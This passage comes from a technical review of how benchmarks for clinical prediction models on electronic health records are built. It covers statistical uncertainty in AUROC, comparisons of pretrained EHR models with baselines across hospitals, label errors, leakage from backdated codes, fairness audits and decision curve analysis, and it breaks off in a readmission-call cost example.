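With only about 14 positives in the SickKids test set, the baseline's confidence interval on low sodium runs from 0.579 to 0.957. It is this wide because the AUROC is an average over positive cases of the share of negative cases that the model ranks below each one. The standard error of that average is approximately

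SE ≈ √(s² / n₊ + u² / n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and s and u are the standard deviations of the shares among the positives and the negatives. The SickKids test set has about 5,700 negatives and only 14 positives, so the second term is tiny and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the positives.

Suppose the baseline ranked 11 of the 14 children above 98% of the negatives and the other three above only 6%. The AUROC would be 0.783, s would be 0.38 and the standard error would be 0.10. The interval would extend about 0.20 either way, which is close to the published one. If the baseline had ranked one of those three children above 98% of the negatives instead of 6%, its AUROC would have risen by 0.066, which is more than the adapted model's average gain over all eight tasks.

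The adapted model's interval on low sodium is much narrower, from 0.933 to 0.978, which suggests that it ranked nearly all 14 children high. But the gap between the two models is uncertain. If their errors were independent, its interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.36. In MIMIC, where the test set has about 58 low-sodium cases, the gap is 0.047, so the adapted model's true advantage is probably well below 0.174.

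For an AUROC near 0.8, s is often around 0.25. A test set then needs about 270 positives to estimate one model's AUROC to within 0.03. At SickKids, only the long-stay and readmission tasks have that many. A comparison of two models on the same patients can be more precise, because some of the random error affects both models equally.

Guo and colleagues accounted for task choice in the uncertainty of the average by repeatedly resampling both patients and tasks with replacement. About a third of these draws leave out low sodium, and about a quarter include it two or more times. The resulting interval for the adapted model's average gain at SickKids runs from 0.013 to 0.099. The gain is therefore unlikely to be zero, but a similar set of eight tasks could have made it look several times larger or smaller. Resampling can't represent kinds of task missing from the original set, such as new diagnoses.

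### The number of labels

Wornow and colleagues varied the number of training labels in EHRSHOT. For each task, they trained both models on k positive and k negative cases, with k rising from 1 to 128, and then on the full training set. They always tested on the same held-out patients.

The pretrained model had the higher average in all four task groups up to k = 64 cases per class. Above that, it still led on the operational tasks, but the baseline overtook it on new diagnoses. Wornow and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next code in a record may have prepared the model poorly for forecasting a diagnosis up to a year ahead. They also suggest that a few earlier codes may strongly predict a particular disease, a rule that trees can find quickly once they have enough examples.

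The changing mix of tasks may have affected where the lines crossed. Wornow and colleagues stopped at k = 64 for coeliac disease because it has only 62 positive training labels, so the average at k = 128 apparently covers five diseases instead of six. Scores for the rare diseases are also noisy, since the test set has 13 patients with a new coeliac diagnosis and 19 with lupus.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their own eight tasks, which separates the effect of label count from that of task content. At SickKids, the Stanford model without further pretraining led the baseline by 0.185 when both had 32 training cases, and by 0.025 when they had 1,024. In MIMIC, the lead fell from 0.158 to −0.007, effectively a tie. Benchmark designers can therefore favour either kind of model through the number of labels they choose, even if the outcomes stay the same.

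The two studies may disagree about long stay partly because EHRSHOT has 681 positive training labels for that task, while the SickKids training set has about 4,300. EHRSHOT also tested the Stanford model on patients from the hospital system that supplied the model's pretraining data.

### Operational tasks and diseases at Columbia

Jeanselme and colleagues compared six pretrained models with conventional baselines on three operational tasks and 11 diseases. They kept the pretrained models frozen and trained on up to 100,000 labelled cases per task. For each task they reported the best of four baselines, which combined two ways of summarising the record with either trees or logistic regression. Averaging their scores by group gives this ranking:

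| Model | Three operational tasks | Rank | 11 diseases | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEHR-GPT | 0.862 | 1 | 0.726 | 5 |
| MOTOR | 0.858 | 2 | 0.766 | 1 |
| Best baseline | 0.836 | 3 | 0.735 | 2 |
| LLAMA | 0.816 | 4 | 0.728 | 4 |
| MAMBA | 0.808 | 5 | 0.729 | 3 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.799 | 6 | 0.716 | 6 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.751 | 7 | 0.662 | 7 |

CEHR-GPT drops from first on operational tasks to fifth on disease tasks. The disease averages ranked second to fifth are within 0.01 of each other, so their exact order means little. But CEHR-GPT's 0.026 lead over the baseline on operational tasks clearly disappears on disease tasks.

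CEHR-GPT's design may suit tasks about hospital stays. The model learns to predict the next item in a record, and its developers insert markers for the days that pass within each stay, so it is trained directly to predict how a stay continues. It had the best long-stay score, 0.870 against 0.829 for the baseline. MOTOR learns to predict the time until each of about 8,000 codes appears, which is closer to a disease prediction task.

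The three operational tasks (death, readmission and long stay) also ranked the entries in nearly the same order. The baseline came third on all of them, behind MOTOR and CEHR-GPT, and CORE-BEHRT came last. Adding readmission and long stay to death therefore provided little information for comparing these seven entries. On the disease tasks, the baseline finished anywhere from first to last.

#### Where the baseline won

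| Disease | Best baseline | Best pretrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease | 0.581 | 0.789 | +0.208 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.714 | 0.809 | +0.095 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.674 | 0.729 | +0.055 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.729 | 0.782 | +0.053 |
| High blood pressure | 0.731 | 0.774 | +0.043 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.707 | 0.749 | +0.042 |
| Lupus | 0.716 | 0.750 | +0.034 |
| Heart attack | 0.828 | 0.845 | +0.017 |
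| Stroke | 0.882 | 0.876 | −0.006 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.807 | 0.759 | −0.048 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.720 | 0.650 | −0.070 |

Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may miss rare conditions, because stroke and leukaemia both have a prevalence below 1%. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. Pretrained models did better than the baseline on coeliac disease and lupus, which are probably about as rare as leukaemia. All three have Brier scores (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) of about 0.001. When an outcome is rare and a well-calibrated model ranks patients only moderately well, the Brier score is close to the prevalence, so each disease probably affects around one patient in 1,000. The baseline did better on schizophrenia, which isn't rare in its cohort, since 636 of the 3,270 patients developed it.

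Chance could account for some of the baseline's wins. The stroke result is a tie, given standard errors of 0.006 to 0.008. For leukaemia, the standard errors are close to 0.03, and the winning baseline was the best of four. Logistic regression on event counts scored 0.720 and trees on the same counts scored 0.491, so pretraining would have appeared much better than the baseline if only the trees had been tried.

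The standard errors reported for the schizophrenia result, 0.004 to 0.005, are probably too small and make it look more secure than it is. Jeanselme and colleagues resampled individual predictions instead of patients, and they acknowledge that this may understate the uncertainty for new patients. If 30% of the 636 patients were in the test set, as in the overall split, a standard error of about 0.02 would be more realistic.

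Training the whole model instead of keeping it frozen didn't reliably help. Jeanselme and colleagues tried this with three of the pretrained models, on tasks where at least one of them had trailed the baseline. For stroke, it improved neither LLAMA nor MOTOR.

Coeliac disease, which is rare, also has a large effect on the overall result, as low sodium does at SickKids. MOTOR's average gain over the baseline is 0.029 across all 14 tasks, but 0.015 without coeliac disease. Jeanselme and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging ranks instead of scores, so a very large win on one task moves a model up by only a few places. But a gap of 0.001 can then count as much as a gap of 0.1.

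### Seventy-four tasks at SickKids

Larger task sets let researchers detect much smaller differences. Guo, Lee and colleagues pretrained eight versions of one model and tested each on 74 tasks. The versions differed in how they converted the record into tokens, the units that a model reads:

- **Values:** a glucose result can be one token that includes its size, or two tokens, one for the test and one for the size.
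- **Time:** the model can receive the patient's age in days at each event, or read extra tokens for the gaps between events.
- **Workflow:** a blood test can appear once, when the result arrives, or three times, at ordering, collection and result.

Using single tokens for values raised the average AUROC by 0.008 and improved it on 73 of the 74 tasks. Using age in days raised the average by 0.007, with improvements on 71 tasks. Adding the workflow stages also raised it by 0.007, but improved only 64 tasks. The study didn't include a count-based baseline, so it can't show whether pretraining itself helped.

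The size of each gain depends on the type of task. Averaging the published scores over the four matched pairs of models gives these figures:

| Change | Low sodium, low glucose, high potassium, low haemoglobin, low platelets | Ten medication tasks | Death, long stay, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens for values | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.005 |
| Adding workflow stages | +0.006 | +0.011 | +0.003 |

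A benchmark of laboratory tasks would therefore make single tokens look like the more important change, while a benchmark of medication tasks would favour workflow stages. Workflow stages probably help with medication tasks because they show orders before the drug is given. If a doctor orders morphine at 22:00 and a nurse gives it at 06:00, a record with workflow stages already contains the order at midnight, so the model's prediction may rely on a decision that staff have already made. Morphine had the largest gain of the ten medication tasks, at 0.026.

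Winning on 73 of 74 tasks is strong evidence, but weaker than 73 independent experiments would be, because the tasks share patients and 44 of them involve laboratory results, many of which are correlated.

Guo, Lee and colleagues then applied the SickKids models to 13 tasks in MIMIC. Using single tokens for values again gained 0.008, but the other two changes no longer had a detectable effect. Scores on rare tasks can also be noisy. The eight versions scored from 0.670 to 0.723 on high haemoglobin, which has 88 positive admissions, but from 0.849 to 0.857 on low haemoglobin, which has 15,397.

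*PORTER* represents each event by a written description, so it can process codes it never saw in pretraining. On the 74 SickKids tasks, its average AUROC matched that of a similar model with a fixed vocabulary. When its developers moved both models to MIMIC, *PORTER* did better on 31 of 36 tasks, while the fixed-vocabulary model had to discard 69% of events. A benchmark that used only SickKids data would not have shown *PORTER*'s main advantage, however many tasks it had. The 36 MIMIC tasks cover only laboratory results and the three operational outcomes, so they don't show whether the advantage extends to tasks about drugs or scans.

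### Changing the definition of a task

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the patient cohorts for 38 experiments from 28 published studies that predicted death using MIMIC data. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and the largest discrepancy was 11,767 patients. Many papers therefore didn't describe their cohorts well enough for others to reproduce them, even with the same database. In *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023), van de Water and colleagues found that the choice of dataset, cohort definition and data preparation often affected performance more than the type of model did.

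The MIMIC results from Toronto and Columbia allow a rougher comparison. Both teams predicted death, long stay and readmission at the same Boston hospital, but with different rules.

| Task | Toronto baseline | Toronto best pretrained | Columbia baseline | Columbia best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.882 | 0.929 |
| Long stay | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Readmission | 0.619 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.741 |

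The best model depends on the set of rules for two of the three tasks. The baseline does best on long stay under the Toronto rules and on readmission under the Columbia rules. The teams also used different pretrained models, baseline features and releases of MIMIC, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Two of the winning margins are under 0.01. Still, the baseline's score differs by 0.023 to 0.131 between the two sets of rules, which is often more than the gap between models within a study.

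The long-stay scores fall even though the Columbia models use data from more of each stay. A likely reason is that waiting 48 hours excludes the patients who go home before then, many of whom are easy to identify as short-stay patients.

The readmission cohorts seem to differ even more, though both tasks are called "30-day readmission". Under the Toronto rules, most patients were new and 0.6% returned. In Jeanselme and colleagues' cohort, the prevalence p must be at least about 20%, because one of their models had good calibration and a Brier score of 0.163, and a well-calibrated model's Brier score can't exceed p(1 − p). They also required two years of earlier records, which probably selects people who visit the hospital often.

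Two SickKids studies allow a similar comparison for laboratory cut-offs. The 2023 study used severe cut-offs, and the 2026 study used the hospital's reference ranges. Both include a model pretrained only on SickKids records. For 2026, the comparison uses the version of that model with single tokens for values, age in days and no workflow stages.

| Task | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low sodium | 0.936 | 0.850 |
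| Low platelets | 0.966 | 0.884 |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.932 | 0.882 |
| Low glucose | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| High potassium | 0.848 | 0.835 |
| Average of the five | 0.921 | 0.866 |
| Average of death, long stay and readmission | 0.863 | 0.855 |

The laboratory average falls by 0.055 and the operational average by 0.008. The models, years and test patients also changed, but those changes should have affected both groups, so most of the extra fall in the laboratory scores probably comes from the change in cut-offs. A child whose sodium will become dangerously low may already look very ill at midnight, while one whose sodium will fall just below the reference range may look much like the other patients.

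### Which rankings hold up

Some differences between pretrained models persist when the tasks change. Further pretraining on local records improved the Stanford model on all eight tasks at SickKids and on seven of eight in MIMIC. The exception was readmission, which had only about 39 positives in the test set. MOTOR beat the best baseline on 11 of 14 tasks at Columbia and five of six in MIMIC.

The bottom of the Columbia ranking was just as stable. CORE-BEHRT came last on 18 of the 20 tasks across the two datasets, possibly because its inputs include neither laboratory results nor procedures.

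Comparisons between pretrained models and baselines are less stable. They are most consistent for death in hospital, where the best pretrained model beat the baselines in all four comparisons (one at SickKids, one at Columbia and two in MIMIC). Results for long stay, readmission and rare diseases depend on the hospital, the label rule and the number of positive cases. A paper claiming that pretraining beats conventional models by a few hundredths of AUROC should therefore report the scores and the number of positive cases for each task.

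Even a stable ranking of models applies only to one measure of performance. MOTOR had the best average rank for AUROC at Columbia but ranked sixth of seven for calibration, although the differences in calibration were small when the models had plenty of labels. With few labels, the baseline's average calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the pretrained models. A hospital that needs accurate probabilities might therefore choose a different model than a hospital that only needs to rank its patients by risk.

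## Studies of what the recorded labels measure

A hospital database contains only what staff noticed and recorded, so a label of "no" can mean either that the event didn't happen or that nobody recorded it. Benchmark scoring nevertheless treats every label as correct.

### What a test order reveals

Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well these orders predict survival. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 patients who visited either of two large Boston hospitals in one year. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result at random and checked whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended. They then compared predictions based on the result with predictions based on its timing (the hour, the weekday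 and the time since the previous test of the same type).

For 233 of the 272 tests, having an order in the record was significantly associated with survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients with the test were more likely to die. The other 22 included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests compared in this way.

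White blood cell counts show how strong the effect can be:

| Result | When staff did the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |

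Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so even a patient with a normal test result at 4 am was probably ill.

The effect is probably smaller in benchmarks that include only hospital admissions. The Boston data mix inpatients with clinic patients, and a test at 4 am mostly indicates that the patient is an inpatient. Adjusting for the setting explained only part of the association between hour and survival. Within a hospital, the association may even reverse. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, notes that staff routinely draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for ward rounds, while patients with worrying symptoms may have tests at other times. It also describes an apparent daily rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients that arose at least partly because sicker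 patients were tested more often.

A model trained on hospital records can score well by detecting that doctors are worried. This is a legitimate use of the data, but doctors learn little from it. The model's predictions could also get worse if the hospital changed its testing routine.

Selective testing also affects which patients enter a cohort. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. Requiring patients to have plenty of data therefore selects sicker people. Jeanselme and colleagues require two years of earlier records, which probably introduces some of this bias at Columbia.

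### Patients whom nobody tested

Researchers who build a laboratory task have to decide whether to count patients who never had the test as negative, exclude them, or treat each test that staff ordered as a separate case.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions and the task is to predict high potassium. After the prediction time, staff test 600 patients and find high potassium in 30. Testing the other 400 would have found eight more. The 600 patients have 3,000 results in total, of which 60 are high. The last column gives the AUROC of a useless model whose only input is whether each patient will be tested.

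| Rule | Cases | Positive | Prevalence | AUROC of the useless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, if staff had tested everyone | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 0.60 |
| Untested patients count as negative | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 0.71 |
| Untested patients excluded | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| Each result is a case | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 0.50 |

When untested patients count as negative, each positive patient outranks the 400 untested ones and ties with the 570 who tested normal, so the AUROC is (400 + 570/2) / 970 ≈ 0.71. The model gets this score without using any information about potassium levels. With the true labels, its AUROC would be only 0.60, because eight of the patients with high potassium are among those it ranks lowest.

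Excluding untested patients removes this advantage, but nobody knows at prediction time who will be tested later, so a hospital would run the model on everyone, including the kinds of patient the cohort excluded. Counting each result separately has the same problem and also gives more weight to patients who have many tests. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reduces that imbalance by limiting how many sequences of results each patient can contribute.

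EHRSHOT treats each laboratory result as a case. Guo and colleagues appear to count untested patients as negative in their 2023 study, though they don't say so. They report the prevalence of each laboratory outcome as a share of the whole cohort, and they don't exclude patients for missing tests. Other researchers could check this in their public code.

Guo, Lee and colleagues seem to have followed the same rule in 2026. Their low-glucose task in MIMIC has only about 1% fewer admissions than their long-stay task, which would be hard to explain if they had excluded everyone without a later glucose test. *PORTER* also mentions no exclusion for untested patients. None of these papers reports how many patients had each test, so readers can't judge the size of the problem.

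At Columbia, 14.3% of laboratory records have no numerical value. Jeanselme and colleagues keep these records as events with a missing value. This works for a model's input, but a task that predicts abnormal laboratory values would also need a rule for labelling them.

### Laboratory results against diagnosis codes

Researchers could use diagnosis codes instead of laboratory cut-offs, since codes exist for conditions such as high potassium and anaemia. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, tested how well this works. An earlier version of their study was the validation work for the 2023 benchmark's tasks.

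The researchers used 59,298 admissions at SickKids and, at Stanford, 24,639 admissions of children and 159,985 of adults. For seven conditions, including the five in the benchmark, they checked whether admissions with an abnormal laboratory result also had a matching code. Treating the laboratory result as the truth, they calculated sensitivity (the share of affected admissions that had the code) and specificity (the share of unaffected admissions that did not). Sensitivity averaged 0.203 and specificity 0.984 across conditions, cohorts and levels of severity.

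The codes missed about four in five abnormal results. Even with high specificity, most of the admissions they mark may not have the condition. If 200 of 10,000 admissions involved a condition, codes with these average figures would mark about 41 of the 200 and about 157 of the other 9,800, so only a fifth of the coded admissions would have the condition. Some of the 157 might be milder cases.

The counts also set an upper limit on how sensitive the codes can be at each hospital. If 810 admissions have severely high potassium and only 38 have a code for high potassium at any level, the codes can identify at most 38 of the 810.

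| Condition | SickKids, severe result | SickKids, any code | Highest possible sensitivity | Stanford children, severe result | Stanford children, any code | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 810 | 38 | 5% | 588 | 353 | 60% |
| Low platelets | 2,328 | 192 | 8% | 1,306 | 2,132 | 100% |
| Low glucose | 1,088 | 209 | 19% | 585 | 412 | 70% |
| Low haemoglobin | 2,675 | 974 | 36% | 1,912 | 4,238 | 100% |
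| Low sodium | 301 | 388 | 100% | 269 | 708 | 100% |

The two groups of children were similar in age, sex, length of stay and death rate. The odds of having a diagnosis code for high potassium were 18 times as high at Stanford, but the odds of a severely high lab result were only 1.8 times as high. A model trained to predict the code would therefore largely learn how each hospital codes. Guo, Morse and colleagues suggest that coding practices may differ between Canada and the United States. One likely reason is that American hospitals have a stronger financial motive to list every diagnosis.

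Some of the four in five cases that weren't coded may not be mistakes. Coders may leave out a brief abnormality that needed no treatment, and doctors may have dismissed some high potassium results because red cells burst in the sample. But a benchmark needs the same rule everywhere, and laboratory results come much closer to that than diagnosis codes do. They still aren't fully comparable between hospitals, since SickKids did significantly fewer tests per day than Stanford's children's hospital for all seven conditions. With each hospital's own reference range, high potassium was more common at SickKids (9.2% against 6.5%), but with a fixed mild cut-off it was more common at Stanford (7.5% against 5.7%).

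A modest number of wrong codes can distort a study of mortality. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automated selection of pneumonia patients with a gold standard. The simple automated approach came close to the gold standard, but errors in a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially.

Careless processing can make code-based labels much worse. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) reconstructed the labels in a public set of chest X-rays linked to MIMIC-IV. Only 36.0% of the images had labels from the admission in which the X-ray was taken, while 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. The labels came from a keyword search that also matched codes for family history, screening and vaccination, and the search for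 "lung cancer" matched cancer anywhere in the body.

Code-based labels may also change as hospitals revise their coding policies. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* gives this as a possible reason why predictions of delirium and sepsis, which used discharge codes as labels, became less well calibrated over time. The study did not test this explanation.

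### Outcomes missing from one hospital's record

A patient who leaves one hospital and is admitted to another two weeks later usually counts as not readmitted. None of the benchmark papers estimates how often this happens. Among older Americans, whose Medicare claims record stays at different hospitals, roughly a fifth to a quarter of 30-day readmissions are to a different hospital. The share probably varies with the number of hospitals nearby, so it could be higher in New York or Boston than in a town with one hospital.

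Suppose 150 of 1,000 discharged patients return to hospital within 30 days, 30 of them elsewhere. The record shows a readmission rate of 12% instead of 15%, so a model that is perfectly calibrated to the labels will underestimate the true risk by a fifth. The AUROC changes much less if the missing cases are a random sample. A model with a true AUROC of 0.77 would score

(850 × 0.77 + 30 × 0.5) / 880 ≈ 0.76

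because 30 of the 880 recorded negatives look just like the positives.

The missing readmissions are unlikely to be random. Patients who live far from the hospital may be more likely to go to one closer to home in an emergency. The model could then learn that distance lowers the risk of readmission, when it only lowers the chance of returning to the same hospital. This would improve the model's score on the recorded labels but make its predictions of actual readmissions worse for those patients.

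Jeanselme and colleagues require 30 days of follow-up, which solves only part of the problem. Someone who spends a week in another hospital and visits a Columbia clinic two months later meets the requirement but still gets a negative label. If a patient's observation ends with the last recorded event, the requirement also excludes healthy people who never come back, which would raise the measured readmission rate.

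#### Deaths after discharge

Hospitals record deaths on their own wards reliably, but doctors may send a dying patient home or to a hospice. That patient is then labeled negative for in-hospital death, even if they die days later. None of the papers here estimates how many deaths the label misses this way. If a hospital with 30 deaths per 1,000 admissions began sending ten of those dying patients to a hospice, its recorded death rate would fall from 3% to 2% without anyone living longer. A model that correctly ranked those ten patients as close to death would get a lower score for doing so.

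The task in *EHRMamba* (2024), predicting death within a month of discharge, includes these patients, but only if the database records deaths outside hospital. The two hospitals in Agniel and colleagues' study found most deaths by matching patients' details to a federal death file. Missing or incorrect details can prevent a match. The researchers also did not have the dates of death.

*An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared a database of lung cancer patients with a more complete source of death records. Among patients whose deaths were missing from the database, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. A record that stops can be a sign of death, and treating it as survival adds errors among the sickest patients. For one group on chemotherapy, the missing deaths lengthened estimated median survival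 by about half a month. In a simulated database that captured only 63.4% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months.

### Inputs that give away the outcome

Inputs that contain future information can inflate a model's score even when the label is correct. The most common source of this leakage is diagnosis codes that coders enter after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for predicting outcomes of the current admission used such codes as inputs. They then trained models on the codes of 180,640 patients, and these models predicted death in hospital with high accuracy. The most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care.

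Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, measured the effect of backdated diagnoses on an outcome used as a proxy for death. They built one version of the records with backdated diagnoses and another with only the information available at the prediction time.

| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 |
| Available only | Available only | 0.829 |
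| Backdated | Available only | 0.642 |

Backdating raised the score by 0.136, several times the usual gap between a pretrained model and a baseline. A team that tested only on backdated records would think it had an excellent model. When tested on realistic records, the model trained on backdated records did much worse than one trained on realistic records, presumably because it had learned to rely on codes that were no longer there.

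Laboratory results can leak in the same way. Yang and colleagues describe a MIMIC-IV patient who had blood drawn for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, with the result available at 48 hours. If the database files the result under the time of the blood draw, a model predicting at 44 hours can use a value that no doctor has yet. Yang and colleagues therefore include an event only if both the event time and the time its data became available are before the prediction. In a public sample of MIMIC-IV, the data became available after the event time for 71% of events with a timestamp.

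Wornow and colleagues move billing codes to the end of the visit, which stops models from using them too early in EHRSHOT tasks that make predictions on the admission day. This doesn't fully solve the problem for readmission if the prediction time is 11:59 pm on the discharge day, because the model can use codes that a coder might not enter for several more days. The effect is probably small, since these codes describe the stay that has just ended, not the next one.

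Leaks can also come from variables that seem harmless. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its mortality model mistakenly included the total length of the intensive care stay as an input. This length is linked to death and isn't known until the stay ends. The paper's new results replace the old ones.

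The choice of cohort can also inflate scores artificially. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) predicts death after discharge, and scores rose when the cohort included patients who had already died in hospital.

#### Comfort care orders

Some inputs reveal the outcome even when they meet every rule about timing. If doctors and a family agree on the first afternoon to stop treatment and keep a patient comfortable, the order is in the record by midnight. A model is allowed to use the order, but the high risk of death it predicts only reflects that decision.

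Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on ordinary data, and a fifth of the patients who later die already have a comfort care order. If almost no survivors have one, the model can use the order to rank those patients above nearly all survivors, which raises its AUROC to about 0.88 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.85). This gain of 0.03 is similar to the differences between models in these benchmarks. Researchers could exclude patients who have an order by the prediction time, or report the score with and without them. Neither option uses future information, because the order is already in the record.

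### Bias in the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark

In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) examined the intensive care mortality task that Harutyunyan and colleagues built from MIMIC-III. They reproduced the original model, tested it on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford, and then retrained it on the Stanford data.

| Measure | Trained and tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | Trained and tested at Stanford |
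|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of death in the test set | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Share of deaths that the model flagged | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The accuracy looks high because most patients survived. Predicting survival for every patient would have been right 88.4% of the time in Boston and 89.8% at Stanford. At the risk threshold Röösli and colleagues used, the model missed about three-quarters of the deaths in Boston and four-fifths at Stanford. These misses are partly due to the threshold, since a lower one would catch more deaths but raise more false alarms. Calibration was also worse at Stanford, where the Boston model predicted an average risk of 7.0% but 10.2% of patients died.

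In the Boston test set, the model ranked patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) less accurately than patients with private insurance, although the two groups had nearly the same death rate (8.5% and 8.3%). It also did worse for Black patients than for white patients. The gap for Medicaid patients disappeared when Röösli and colleagues applied the Boston model at Stanford, but returned after they retrained it. The gap for Black patients persisted at Stanford and widened after retraining.

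The retraining result for Black patients is uncertain because the sample is small. The whole Stanford cohort has only 354 stays by Black patients, with about 33 deaths, and the test set used after retraining contains only some of these stays. The Boston finding is based on more data, and chance is a less likely explanation for the gap because it appeared at both hospitals.

Label errors probably don't explain these gaps, since hospitals should record deaths on their wards equally well for every group. A similar audit of readmission would be harder to interpret. If patients on Medicaid more often returned to a different hospital, their labels would be less complete, which could make a model look biased or fair. Missing data on group membership also makes audits harder, and at Columbia, race is missing for more than 60% of patients.

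### How well the record captures each outcome

Of the four outcomes, the record captures long stay best, because the label needs only the times of admission and discharge. It captures in-hospital death almost as well. These deaths are almost always recorded, but the label misses people who leave to die elsewhere, and their number depends on local hospice care.

Abnormal laboratory values come third. A measured value is much more reliable than a diagnosis code, but the label also depends on a doctor's decision to order the test. Very ill adults usually have frequent blood tests, so this matters less for severe abnormalities in adults than for mild abnormalities or for children, who may go through a whole admission without a particular test.

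Readmission ranks last because a single hospital's record can miss a fifth or more of readmissions, and the missing ones are probably not a random sample. Linking the record to insurance claims or a regional database would fix much of this problem, and readmission could then rank above laboratory values. Predicting new diagnoses would probably rank below all four tasks if the labels came from diagnosis codes alone.

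## Decision theory: when a prediction can change what is done

Even correct forecasts are useful to a hospital only if they change what staff do for at least some patients. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will probably develop dangerously high potassium. The forecast can help if a doctor or nurse sees it in time to act, and if the available action does more good than harm for patients at that level of risk. It would add very little on a ward where nurses already repeat the potassium test for all patients every six hours.

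### The risk threshold

Let p be a patient's probability of the outcome. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the harm of acting on one who would not, including side effects, cost and staff time. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the risk threshold:

p = H / (H + B)

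*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold from "profit" and "loss", and notes that how these are weighed is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. If the benefit of a necessary action is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one, the threshold is 10%.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A hospital could therefore sensibly use different thresholds for the same outcome,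 phoning patients whose risk of readmission is at least 10% but sending a nurse to visit only those whose risk is at least 30%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a hospital has chosen a threshold t, it can score a model by its net benefit:

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of patients the model flags correctly, FP is the number it flags wrongly, and n is the total number of patients. The last factor equals H / B, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as true ones. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding five true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

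A model also has to beat two strategies that need no model. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero, and acting on everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t / (1 − t), where π is the prevalence and t is the threshold. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. Their AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.61, but neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold was above 30%. Few men would require a risk that high before agreeing to a biopsy.

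Vickers and colleagues also argue that a hospital should choose the strategy with the highest expected net benefit even if its lead isn't statistically significant. A doctor has to do something with the next patient, and waiting for more data means continuing with current practice. Vickers and colleagues would use the uncertainty to decide whether more research is worthwhile. Benchmark researchers, by contrast, can report that two models are too close to separate.

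### A readmission call programme

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, of whom 120 would return within 30 days without a call. Nurses can phone patients after discharge for $75 per patient. A readmission costs $15,000, and the calls prevent 5% of readmissions. The 5% is invented but modest, since *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* cites earlier research in which 11 to 13% of unplanned readmissions may have been preventable.

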